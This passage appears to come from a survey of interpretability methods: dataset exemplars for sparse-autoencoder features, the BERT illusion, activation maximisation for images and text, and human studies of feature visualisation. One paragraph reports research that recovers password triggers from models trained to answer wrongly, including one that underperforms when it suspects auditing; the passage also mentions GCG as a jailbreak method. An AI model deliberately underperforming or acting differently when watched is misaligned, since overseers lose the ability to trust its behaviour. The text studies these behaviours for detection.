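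Studies also differ on what counts as active. Paulo and colleagues want a description to cover every non-zero activation. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), which studies a model of protein sequences, sets a threshold for each feature at the 80th percentile of its non-zero activations. It counts positions above the threshold as active and uses the weaker ones as difficult negative examples. A weak activation that is an example under the first rule could therefore be a counterexample under the second. The description "Arabic script", which fits the strong activations of Bricken and colleagues' feature better than the weak ones, would score higher under the second rule. Both rules are valid, but scores obtained under them aren't comparable.

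Many neurons in image networks are somewhat active on most pictures, so they need a slightly different approach. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) first divides the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by their median. A high ratio means the neuron responds much more strongly to a few images than to a typical one, so it is worth describing from its top 20 images. The ratio would not be useful for an SAE feature, because its median activation is normally zero.

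Inputs chosen at random, without looking at the activation, make poor exemplars. If a feature is active on 1 text in 10,000, a sample of 40 random texts has only a 0.4% chance of including an active one. Random texts are still useful as a baseline and as inactive texts for the final test, although they make that test rather easy.

### How exemplars mislead

Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions were less accurate on weaker activations under all three sampling rules, and that the loss was steepest for descriptions written from the highest activations. Those descriptions were also better at rejecting inactive texts, because they were narrower. A researcher who tests a description only on strong examples and random inactive texts will see this advantage but miss the loss of accuracy on weaker activations.

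Properties that occur together are harder to notice, because the test texts usually come from the same corpus as the exemplars. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but whose automated description was just "belt". The description did well on natural texts, but the sentences a language model wrote from it were not specific enough to activate the feature strongly. Presumably few of the inactive texts mentioned a belt of any kind, so the natural data gave little evidence against the broader description. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features whose descriptions scored well on natural texts but poorly on generated ones.

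Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so random inactive texts rarely contain the token that a feature seems to respond to. Such texts can't show whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in a certain context. A partial remedy is to pick inactive texts that resemble the active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. These are still natural texts, so the method can only find distinctions that the corpus contains.

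A dataset sample can miss rare triggers altogether. In the 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, an average of 15% of the 131,000 features in each layer were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a text collection closer to what these SAEs were trained on, only 1% were never active. Using pieces of text with 1,024 tokens instead of 256 reduced the share of never-active features on RedPajama-v2 from 15% to 5%, so some features apparently need more preceding text than a short piece contains.

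Sampling can miss a rare trigger for a feature that also has thousands of ordinary activations. This is more dangerous than a feature that never activates in the sample, because in that case the researcher at least knows that something is missing. If the trigger occurs once in 50 million tokens, a sample of 10 million has only an 18% chance of including it. The other examples would not reveal the gap, and a test on another 10 million tokens would probably miss the trigger too.

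### When another corpus gives another description

The best-known warning about relying on one corpus predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. For each sentence, they recorded the layer's 768 activations, one per neuron, at a special token that represents the sentence. Their 624,712 sentences came from four corpora: questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and online novels.

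In the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each corpus alone would have suggested a clear but different description of the neuron.

To find out how common this was, two researchers judged each group of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, those for a random direction in activation space, or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups for neurons, 82% of the groups for random directions, and 14% of the groups of random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

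The result for random directions means that a convincing pattern among a neuron's top ten exemplar sentences is very weak evidence that this particular neuron is a meaningful unit in the network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be near one another and share a topic. The four corpora also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in each are about different things. Differences between annotators also contributed, as one found 1.6 patterns per group and another found 0.56. Unusual sentences were another possible cause, since one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of the Quora sentences.

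They also looked at the whole range of activation and found patterns that held across corpora. They divided the sentences into five bands of activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from band to band. In a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, compared with fewer than one in a million by chance. BERT's neurons therefore carry some general information, but looking only at the ten sentences that activate a neuron most tends to miss it.

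SAE features should be less prone to this illusion because they are inactive on most inputs. A BERT neuron has ten top-activating sentences even in a corpus that contains nothing it responds to, whereas a sparse feature may not activate on any sentence in such a corpus. Mixed corpora also offer some protection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and reports that each set of top examples came from at least two of them. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for a neuron whose strongest activations come from only one kind of text.

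Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions from RedPajama-v2 and the Pile had similar median scores on whole texts, 0.74 and 0.76. Individual features' scores could still differ between corpora. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested this with the Pile, C4 (a collection of general web text), Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, which would be 1 if every feature kept its score on every corpus. For judging whole texts, the share was 0.15 in a small model, Pythia-160M, and 0.41 in a larger one, Apertus-8B.

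Some of this is legitimate, since a feature for programming terms has little to respond to on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are fairly similar. In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the corpus the same and only drew a different random set of activating examples. The stable share was then 0.18 for the small model and 0.07 for the larger one, compared with 0.82 and 0.93 when they only reworded the descriptions. Much of the apparent effect of the corpus may therefore be noise from using few examples.

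The wording of the descriptions stayed similar throughout, according to automatic measures. In BERT, by contrast, a unit that seemed to respond to songs in one corpus seemed to respond to dates in another. The similar wording suggests that SAE descriptions are more stable than their scores, but automatic measures could easily miss a small difference that matters, like the one between "belt" and "under someone's belt". Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new random draws before trusting a difference in scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several corpora, which detects different problems.

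### What natural data does well

A dataset shows how often each kind of input occurs, which a set of chosen inputs cannot. Suppose a unit activates on all 50 sentences an experimenter writes that name a chess opening, and on only 1% of other sentences. If 1 text in 10,000 names an opening, a million texts contain 100 that name one and activate the unit, and about 10,000 that activate it without naming one. So in ordinary use, about 99% of the texts that activate the unit don't name an opening, even though the experiment made it look like a good detector of chess openings. A few random activating examples from a dataset would make this obvious.

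How often a unit is active in a corpus indicates how often it will be active in actual use only to the extent that the corpus resembles that use. Frequencies measured on encyclopedia articles, for example, are a poor guide to how often a unit will be active in a chat assistant.

Sampling can also find triggers that an experimenter would not have proposed. Someone who thinks a feature responds to buffers might test shock absorbers, chemical solutions and computer memory, but probably not a television series.

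Natural examples also come with realistic context. Liu and colleagues compared two sets of initial descriptions of 100 features, using their combined score for activating prompts and boundary inputs. Descriptions written from stored dataset examples scored 82.1%, compared with 72.7% for those written after testing vocabulary tokens one at a time, with no surrounding text. The gap shrank to about three points after an agent revised both sets.

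## Optimising an input to activate a unit

A dataset search can only return inputs that are already in the dataset. Activation maximisation constructs a new input by starting from almost any input and changing it in small steps until the unit's activation is high. This works well for images, because slightly changing a pixel gives another image. Text is harder because one token can't be changed gradually into another.

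### Following the gradient

Let $a(\mathbf{x})$ be the unit's activation on an image $\mathbf{x}$. The goal is to find the image

$$\mathbf{x}^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\,a(\mathbf{x}).$$

No formula gives this image directly, so researchers search for it:

1. Start with an image $\mathbf{x}$ of random pixels.
2. Run the network forward to get the activation, then backward to get its gradient with respect to every pixel.
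3. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation, where $\nabla a(\mathbf{x})$ is the gradient and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step:

$$\mathbf{x}\leftarrow\mathbf{x}+\epsilon\,\nabla a(\mathbf{x}).$$

4. Repeat until the activation reaches a chosen level or the steps run out.

This search works much like training a network, except that it changes the input instead of the weights. It stops at a local maximum of the unit's activation near its starting point, and other inputs may activate the unit more strongly.

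Without further constraints, the optimised image is usually useless to a person. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. The network confidently classifies it as a bell pepper, but it looks like coloured static. Starting from a photograph can also produce an image that looks almost unchanged but gets a completely different label, such as a school bus classified as an ostrich.

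The noise comes from the large number of pixels. If each number in the image moves by a small amount $\delta$ in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by roughly $\delta\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for number $i$. In an image of 150,528 numbers, changing them all by 0.01 has about the same effect as changing 1,505 typical ones by 1. The optimiser can therefore raise the activation a great deal through changes too small to form a visible object. It also computes each pixel's change separately, and the objective doesn't reward neighbouring pixels for forming a shape.

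### Making the image recognisable

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty $R(\mathbf{x})$ from the objective, so that each step also moves the image towards a lower penalty. *Total variation*, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for static and low for smooth areas. Other penalties discourage extremely bright or dark pixels. Researchers can also blur the image slightly at every step, which has a similar effect without requiring a formula for $R$.

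With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step. A pattern that activates the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place loses its effect after these changes, so the search favours patterns that still activate the unit.

Another approach is to change which numbers the optimiser adjusts. In a *frequency-space parametrisation*, these are the strengths of waves that add up to the image:

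$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_k w_k z_k \boldsymbol{\phi}_k.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\phi}_k$ is a wave with $k$ cycles across the picture, $w_k$ is a fixed weight, and the optimiser adjusts $z_k$. If $g_k$ is the slope of the activation along wave $k$, a gradient step changes $z_k$ by $\epsilon w_k g_k$ and so changes the wave's strength in the image by $\epsilon w_k^2 g_k$. With $w_k=1/k$, a wave with 50 cycles grows 2,500 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle and the same slope. The optimiser can still produce any image, but it reaches smooth ones first. Blurring the gradient has a similar effect. A stricter variant fixes each wave's strength at its average in natural photographs, and the optimiser changes only the wave's position.

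These remedies mostly improve local texture. An optimised bell pepper may still consist of several patches of shiny green skin scattered over the picture. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the network learned to detect only the skin, or that it learned the whole vegetable but adding more skin was easier for the optimiser.

A generative image model constrains the whole picture. It is a second network $G$ that turns a code $\mathbf{h}$, here 4,096 numbers, into a realistic image. The search now maximises $a(G(\mathbf{h}))$ by following the gradient back through both networks to the code. One step can change many pixels together, and the colours and overall structure are more natural. However, some details may come from the generator and have little to do with the unit. The images also vary little and tend to resemble the nine real images that activate the unit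 most, so a researcher who has already seen those may not learn much more.

Nguyen and colleagues combine these ideas in one formula for the change to the image at each step, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as step sizes:

$$\Delta\mathbf{x}=\alpha\,\nabla\log p(y\mid\mathbf{x})+\beta\,\nabla\log p(\mathbf{x})+\text{noise}.$$

The first term moves the image towards whatever the unit $y$ responds to, and the second moves it towards images that are probable in general. The noise adds variety. Setting $\beta$ and the noise to zero gives the unconstrained search. The penalties are rough substitutes for the second term, because nobody can calculate the true probability of an image.

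### Several triggers and similar units

One face-detecting unit in CaffeNet responds to both human and lion faces. An optimised image may show only one of these, and starting again from other random pixels often leads to a similar result. A *diversity term* addresses this by raising the new image's score when it differs from an earlier one. It is hard to decide how different the images should be and how to measure the difference. A pixel-by-pixel comparison, for example, may give a high diversity score to the same face moved to the left.

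Researchers can also sort training images into groups and start one search from the average of each group. This uses the dataset to find possible triggers and optimisation to develop each one. Alternatively, they can activate two units at once. Maximising a bird unit together with an apron unit gives a different bird from maximising it with a candle unit.

Optimisation may also fail to distinguish a unit from its neighbours. An image optimised for the "hartebeest" output is likely to activate the "impala" output as well, sometimes even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. To find what is specific to unit $i$, researchers can instead maximise its share of the layer's activation,

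$$s_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

This favours features that hartebeest have and impala don't. However, the optimiser can also increase $s_i$ by making the impala unit less active, so the image may partly show what the impala unit does not respond to.

### Searching without a gradient

Physiologists can't compute a gradient for a neuron in a living brain. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, describe XDream, an algorithm that needs only the unit's response to each image. It has three parts: an image generator like the one above, the unit, and a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly selects, mixes and randomly changes the codes that do best:

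1. Generate 20 images from random codes.
2. Measure the unit's activation on each image. This is the code's fitness.
3. For each new code, draw two parents from the current 20, with probability proportional to $e^{2(y_i-y_{\min})/\sigma}$. Here $y_i$ is the fitness of code $i$, $y_{\min}$ is the lowest fitness in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.
4. Take half of the new code's numbers from each parent, then add a random amount to half of them.
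5. Generate images from the 20 new codes and repeat, for 500 generations in all.

An image whose activation is one standard deviation higher than another's is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as a parent. This strongly favours images with high activations, but those with lower activations can still be drawn.

Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on artificial networks, where they could compare its images with far more natural images than a physiologist could show an animal. The table gives results from *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) for the CaffeNet output that detects goldfish.

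| Images | Number presented | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of ImageNet | 10,000 | 30.67 |
| All of ImageNet | 1,431,167 | 40.55 |
| XDream | 10,000 | 72.42 |

The best optimised image activated the unit 1.79 times as strongly as any image in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 2.36 times as strongly as the best of an equal number of random ones. Looking at 143 times as many photographs raised the highest activation from a photograph by only 32%. Across the units tested, the maximum from random sampling grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so sampling more images would be a very slow way to match the optimised image.

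In this example, however, sampling was enough to identify the unit. Of the 10,000 random photographs, those that activated it most showed goldfish. XDream found a much stronger stimulus, but this didn't improve the description of the unit. For another output, which detects loudspeakers, parts of the optimised image resemble a loudspeaker, but the image doesn't show a realistic one.

Xiao and Kreiman tested about 100 units in each of 28 layers from seven networks. In 26 of the layers, images optimised by XDream activated the units significantly more than the best images in ImageNet. In the other two, both early layers, XDream wasn't significantly better than a random sample of the same size.

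XDream needs a separate run for each unit, which limits the saving in images. After 143 units, it has presented as many images as ImageNet contains, whereas one pass over ImageNet would have tested every unit in the network.

Much of XDream's efficiency seems to come from the generator. When Xiao and Kreiman let the genetic algorithm adjust raw pixels instead, it worked about as well as the generators only in an early layer and did poorly in later ones. The starting images mattered less. Ten random starts gave final activations with a standard deviation below 10%. Starting from the 20 best images in ImageNet helped in later layers, especially the output layer, which suggests that 10,000 presentations were not enough to find the strongest stimulus there. Starting from mediocre or bad natural images was no better than starting at random.

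The genetic algorithm is particularly suitable for noisy neurons. On noiseless units in later layers, it did worse than two methods that estimate a gradient from small random changes to the code. When Xiao and Kreiman added noise similar to a real neuron's, it did at least as well as both.

### Optimising text

One way to optimise text is to optimise each token's vector directly, then replace it with the vector of the nearest real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, note that this replacement can lose most of the activation. Their method changes whole tokens throughout. It builds on *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), which researchers developed to find prompts that make language models produce objectionable content. GCG repeatedly ranks replacement tokens by the gradient, tries a random selection of the most promising ones, and keeps the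 best resulting prompt.

GCG usually produces gibberish, for much the same reason that unconstrained image optimisation produces static. Thompson and colleagues therefore add a reward for fluency. For a prompt $\mathbf{t}$ of $n$ tokens, they maximise

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{t})=f(\mathbf{t})+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i}),$$

where $f$ is the unit's activation and $p(t_i\mid t_{<i})$ is the probability a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The average of $-\log p$ is the prompt's *cross-entropy*, which is low for predictable text. The best value of $\lambda$ differs from unit to unit, so the algorithm, *evolutionary prompt optimisation* (EPO), keeps eight prompts and gives each a different $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. At every step it makes 32 variants of each prompt, then selects the best of all 256 for each value of $\lambda$. The researcher gets a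 range of prompts, from fluent ones that activate the unit moderately to gibberish that activates it strongly.

One EPO run of 300 steps took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor. It tests 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens each, or about 920,000 tokens. Thompson and colleagues ran it on a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B and compared the results with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, about 540 times as much text. The neuron responds most strongly to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.". Among prompts about as fluent as ordinary text, EPO reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset did, where the overall maximum was about 10. It also found the misspelling "exmaple", the Spanish word "ejemplo", and combinations like "ie example, if", which would be very rare in a corpus.

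These results came from 60 runs, however, whose highest activations ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Together the runs tested about 55 million tokens, a ninth as many as the dataset scan. At activations below about 5, the neuron also responds to many prompts that have nothing to do with examples, so a researcher whose only run peaked in that range could have described it wrongly. Like the strongest exemplars, optimised inputs concentrate on the top of the unit's range, so they can miss this broader behaviour.

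Thompson and colleagues also tested EPO on 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared it with a scan of 100 million dataset tokens. EPO found the highest activations when cross-entropy was not limited, but its advantage came from text that people would hardly ever write. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper limit for natural text of this length, the dataset scan found slightly higher activations.

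### Do optimised texts beat the best natural ones?

Later comparisons used SAE features. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested 205 of them from two language models. The table shows how often each method's best text activated a feature more strongly than the strongest corpus example did.

| Method | Beat the strongest corpus example |
|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% |
| GCG | 68.8% |
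| GPT-4o, given a description and examples | 17.3% |

GPT-4o's figure is low even though it had already seen the strongest examples. Writing a sentence that fits a description is evidently a poor way to maximise a feature, although it may still be a good way to test the description.

The comparison counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Graham and colleagues chose these limits to match human writing, and found that cross-entropy agreed closely with human ratings of fluency. But the upper limit is generous: one of Thompson and colleagues' prompts, which begins "canine not running" and continues with brackets and stray symbols, has a cross-entropy of 8.8. Cross-entropy depends on the model used to measure it, so values from the two studies are only roughly comparable. Still, this prompt suggests that some of the texts that produced stronger activations than the corpus examples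 were also much stranger. The 95.1% is therefore good evidence that EPO can find strong activations, but weaker evidence that it finds them in text people would write.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. EPO reached a higher activation than GCG on only 36.8% of them, compared with the 92.4% that Graham and colleagues had reported. The results probably differ mainly because the two comparisons used different rules. Most of GCG's texts fell outside Graham and colleagues' fluency limits, whereas Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency. Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG from six starting prompts and took the best result, while EPO's population tends to converge on small variations of one prompt.

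Cardoso and colleagues designed their own method, ADAPT, to avoid getting stuck. It builds initial prompts by adding tokens that the language model considers likely, and keeps several groups of prompts separate so that one early success can't replace all the others. It then improves the prompts by replacing tokens, with some replacements found using the gradient and others using the language model. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features and than EPO on 78.6%. A run took about 80 seconds, so covering all 16,000 features of one SAE would take about 15 days on the same processor. They accept that dataset search is effective for surveys of that size, and recommend optimisation for a few units or for targets that no existing survey covers.

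One such target is a pair of features. Few texts in a corpus would strongly activate both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets, but ADAPT produced a prompt for this pair containing "Stark magnet", where "Stark" refers to the Marvel character Tony Stark.

Cardoso and colleagues also examined why text optimisation is so erratic. They found that the gradient gives only a rough prediction of how much a replacement will help. The replacements that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 candidates the gradient ranked highest, although the largest improvements were more common near the top. Random choices during optimisation also affected the results. Because of them, three GCG runs from the same prompt typically differed by 20% of the strongest dataset activation.

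A search can also fail if the score doesn't rise as the input gets closer to the right one. Graham and colleagues tried to recover secret passwords from models trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever the password appeared. They used EPO to maximise the probability of wrong answers instead of a unit's activation. It found a one-word password in 5.1% of attempts, but never found one of two or three tokens, because the score doesn't rise until the whole phrase is present. Searching for a single responsive token in a large vocabulary is difficult for the same reason.

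A better target can supply the missing signal. Another model gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that somebody was auditing it, and maximising wrong answers with EPO did not reveal a convincing trigger. Graham and colleagues then used examples of the trigger to find a direction in activation space that detects it. Maximising the activation along this direction gave texts that produced the behaviour in nearly every case. However, a researcher who has such examples already knows a good deal about the trigger.

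### What a maximum leaves open

A high activation doesn't guarantee that the network processes an optimised image as it would a natural one. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, an image classifier, in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They optimised images for its output units, whose selectivity is known because each unit stands for a class such as "crocodile". They then compared the activations that optimised crocodiles and photographs of crocodiles produced in every earlier layer. On their similarity scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

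The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a photograph of a crocodile was no more similar to an optimised crocodile than to a photograph of a pizza. The two kinds of image apparently activate the same output through largely different paths.

This is a serious problem for using optimised images to explain how the network recognises photographs, but it is less clear that the images are misleading about what the final unit detects. Early layers respond to colours and textures, so a pencil drawing of a crocodile would presumably also differ from a photograph there, even though it clearly shows a crocodile. The measurement can't separate a difference in style from a difference in how the network recognises the animal.

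Geirhos and colleagues also found channels that were never active on any image in the ImageNet training set, including 156 (0.69%) of the channels in ResNet-50, a common network. Optimised images for these channels look as meaningful as those for other channels. Someone who looked only at the optimised images would describe a pattern that plays no part in how the network processes the training images, whereas dataset sampling would show that the channel was inactive. People can also deliberately alter a network so that its visualisations are misleading but its behaviour on natural images hardly changes.

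Suppose optimisation worked perfectly, so that a researcher knew which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. To predict the unit's activation on another input, the researcher could guess the midpoint between the two, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting from this information can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct answer on whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

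The chess unit shows why. Suppose its activation is

$$a = w\,n+(1-w)\,c,$$

where $n$ and $c$ measure, from 0 to 1, how strongly a text names an opening and how strongly it discusses chess. For any $w$ between 0 and 1, the maximum is a text with both properties and the minimum is a text with neither. On a text that only names an opening, however, the activation is $w$, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. Both extremes are the same for a unit that responds almost entirely to the name and one that responds almost entirely to chess. This is an extremely simple function, and real units can be far more complicated. Knowing that the activation is a straight-line function is enough only when there is a single input quantity, because two points then fix the line.

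The proof is about guarantees in the worst case, so it doesn't show that predictions from optimised images are usually bad. It also applies to the strongest exemplar in a dataset, which provides just as little information about other inputs. A random sample, unlike an optimised input, supports a statistical guarantee about further inputs from the same source. Researchers can also keep more than the maximum. XDream tests thousands of related images on the way to its best one, and Xiao and Kreiman suggest studying these to learn about the unit's weaker responses. They agree that even a varied set of ideal stimuli doesn't fully characterise a neuron, and that researchers need to follow it with tests of specific hypotheses.

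Geirhos and colleagues think feature visualisation can still be useful, and propose building networks whose units behave more simply, so that a maximum is more informative. As preliminary support, they found that people understood units better when the optimisation path was straighter at the start, with a correlation of magnitude 0.36. Over the whole path, the magnitude fell to 0.13 and the correlation was no longer significant.

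### Staying close to natural inputs

Another response is to make optimised inputs more natural, as image generators already do to some extent, in the hope that the network will process them more normally. Geirhos and colleagues used a standard method without a generator, so their result doesn't establish how a network would process more realistic optimised images.

For text, Graham and colleagues added two ways of restoring fluency during the search. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o writes variations of the current prompts every 50 steps, and EPO continues optimising from them. In EPO-Inpainting, the program keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations every 15 steps, along with a random selection of the others. A language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides then rewrites the rest. This lets several words change together, which EPO can't do by replacing one token at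 a time. EPO-Inpainting beat ordinary EPO on 60% of features and lost on 37%, within the same fluency limits. It beat the strongest corpus example on 96.9% of features.

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in actual use and more revealing about the model. In one of their supporting examples, the corpus texts that most strongly activated a feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but optimised texts about famous people from the past activated it even more strongly. A researcher could see from reading those texts that the description was too narrow.

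Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency deserves so much weight. When they added a fluency penalty to GCG, larger penalties led to lower activations, so the penalty didn't help the search escape poor solutions. Three raters judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the pattern each feature responds to, and the penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. For GCG without the penalty, ratings were positively correlated with activation (0.645), and most prompts that activated a feature more strongly than the best dataset example were easy to interpret even though they weren't fluent. ADAPT, which applies its full penalty only late in the search, received significantly higher ratings than either version of GCG.

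The raters could see the dataset examples and an explanation of each feature while they judged the prompts. Their ratings therefore show that a person can recognise a known pattern in a strange prompt, which is easier than working out an unknown pattern from the prompt alone.

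## Whether optimised images tell people more than natural ones

An experiment that tests whether an input helps people work out an unknown pattern has to keep the answer from them. Several experiments with images do this by showing people pictures that activate a unit and asking them to predict how it will respond to something new.

It was reasonable to expect optimised images to be informative, because they should contain only what raises a unit's activation, whereas a photograph may show a bird and a branch together. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) still gives this reason for using optimised images alongside dataset examples.

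### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such experiment on units in the middle of a network, using channels of Inception-V1. In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine at the opposite extreme. They had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activates the channel strongly. The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or optimised images, and a control condition had none.

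Ten people familiar with image networks did this for 45 channels. They were right in 92% of trials with photographs as references, 82% with optimised images, and close to 50% with no references, which is the rate expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images.

In a second experiment, 23 people, 13 of them non-experts, saw different numbers of reference images for 80 channels. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the basic comparison online, with 130 people for each kind of reference image (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

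| Participants | Reference images | Optimised | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts | nine from each extreme | 82% | 92% |
| 23 experts and lay people | nine from each extreme | 72% | 91% |
| 23 experts and lay people | one strong | 64% | 73% |
| 260 people online | nine from each extreme | 65% | 84% |

One photograph was about as useful as eighteen optimised images (73% against 72%), which is surprising because optimisation is supposed to isolate what matters to the unit.

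Guessing makes the differences look smaller than they are. Suppose a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of trials and is right at a rate $b$ in the others. Their accuracy is then $a=k+(1-k)b$, so

$$k=\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

If people either know the answer or guess, then with $b=0.5$ the online participants knew it in 30% of trials with optimised images and 68% with photographs. That assumption is a simplification, but the calculation gives a better idea of the size of the gap than the raw percentages do.

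Expertise made no significant difference. Photographs also did better on the nine of the 45 channels that Borowski and colleagues had picked because they seemed easy to interpret. But the more helpful kind of image varied between individual channels. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with optimised images and nine with photographs, and for another it was the reverse. Ten answers per channel are too few to rely on, but the variation is some reason to look at both kinds of image.

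### Whether the comparison was fair

Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. In the first experiment, the strong references came from roughly the 90 photographs that activate the channel most, and the correct answer came from the next 20. If all of these show a bird on a branch, a participant who wrongly thinks the channel responds to branches will still choose correctly. Participants can therefore succeed by noticing anything the strongest photographs have in common, whether or not the channel responds to it.

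Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict activations on more photographs, but it doesn't help to decide whether a unit responds to "bird" or "branch", a task optimised images were supposed to be better for.

The optimised images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the optimisation once activation reached natural levels, but this gave low-contrast images that hardly resembled anything meaningful. The network may also process optimised images along largely different paths from natural ones, as Geirhos and colleagues found for output units.

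Another possible flaw is that participants can answer by elimination. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they recognised the photograph that resembled the weak references and chose the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how often this works by replacing the strong references with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which carry little information about what activates it. People were still right in 60.0% of trials for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

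Elimination could favour photographs if natural weak references are easier to recognise than optimised ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants still scored nine points higher with photographs when they saw a single strong image and no weak references. It may explain part of the 19-point gap between photographs and optimised images when the same participants saw the full display.

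### Predicting the effect of a change

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed their main experiment in 2021 to test the causal question directly. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square 40% as wide as the picture. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants saw nine strongly activating reference images and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

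In this task, people need to know which part of an image the unit responds to, not just what the photographs that activate it most have in common. If one copy hides the bird and the other hides the branch, someone who is wrong about which of the two the unit responds to will choose the wrong copy.

The experiment covered 18 units of Inception-V1, with 50 online participants in each of five conditions:

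| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised | 67% |
| Natural | 66–67% |
| Five natural and four optimised | 66–67% |
| Natural, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. By the formula above, with $b=0.6$, nine optimised images gave people the answer in about 17% of trials, and photographs did about the same. So optimised images no longer did worse than photographs, but they didn't show the expected advantage.

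With 50 people per condition, the difference between optimised and natural images is uncertain by five or six points either way. Either kind could still have a moderate advantage, but an advantage as large as the one photographs had in the earlier task is very unlikely.

Why all the scores were so low is less clear. Carelessness is unlikely to be the reason, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. Simple rules give scores nearly as high as those of people with references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy in which the square covers the more uniform area. People with no references probably used similar rules.

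Most puzzlingly, the blurred photographs gave no measurable benefit over ordinary ones, even though the blurring highlighted the most important part of each reference image. Perhaps people recognised the pattern but couldn't tell which square hid more of it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a square of fixed size can't cover a feature precisely, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies' activations differed more. The task may therefore be too insensitive to detect a real difference between kinds of reference image. The result removes the evidence that optimised images have a causal advantage, but it is weaker evidence that they have none.

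### Larger and newer networks

Researchers had developed the optimisation method largely on Inception-V1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks. Participants gave more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. The networks ranged in size from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of about a million.

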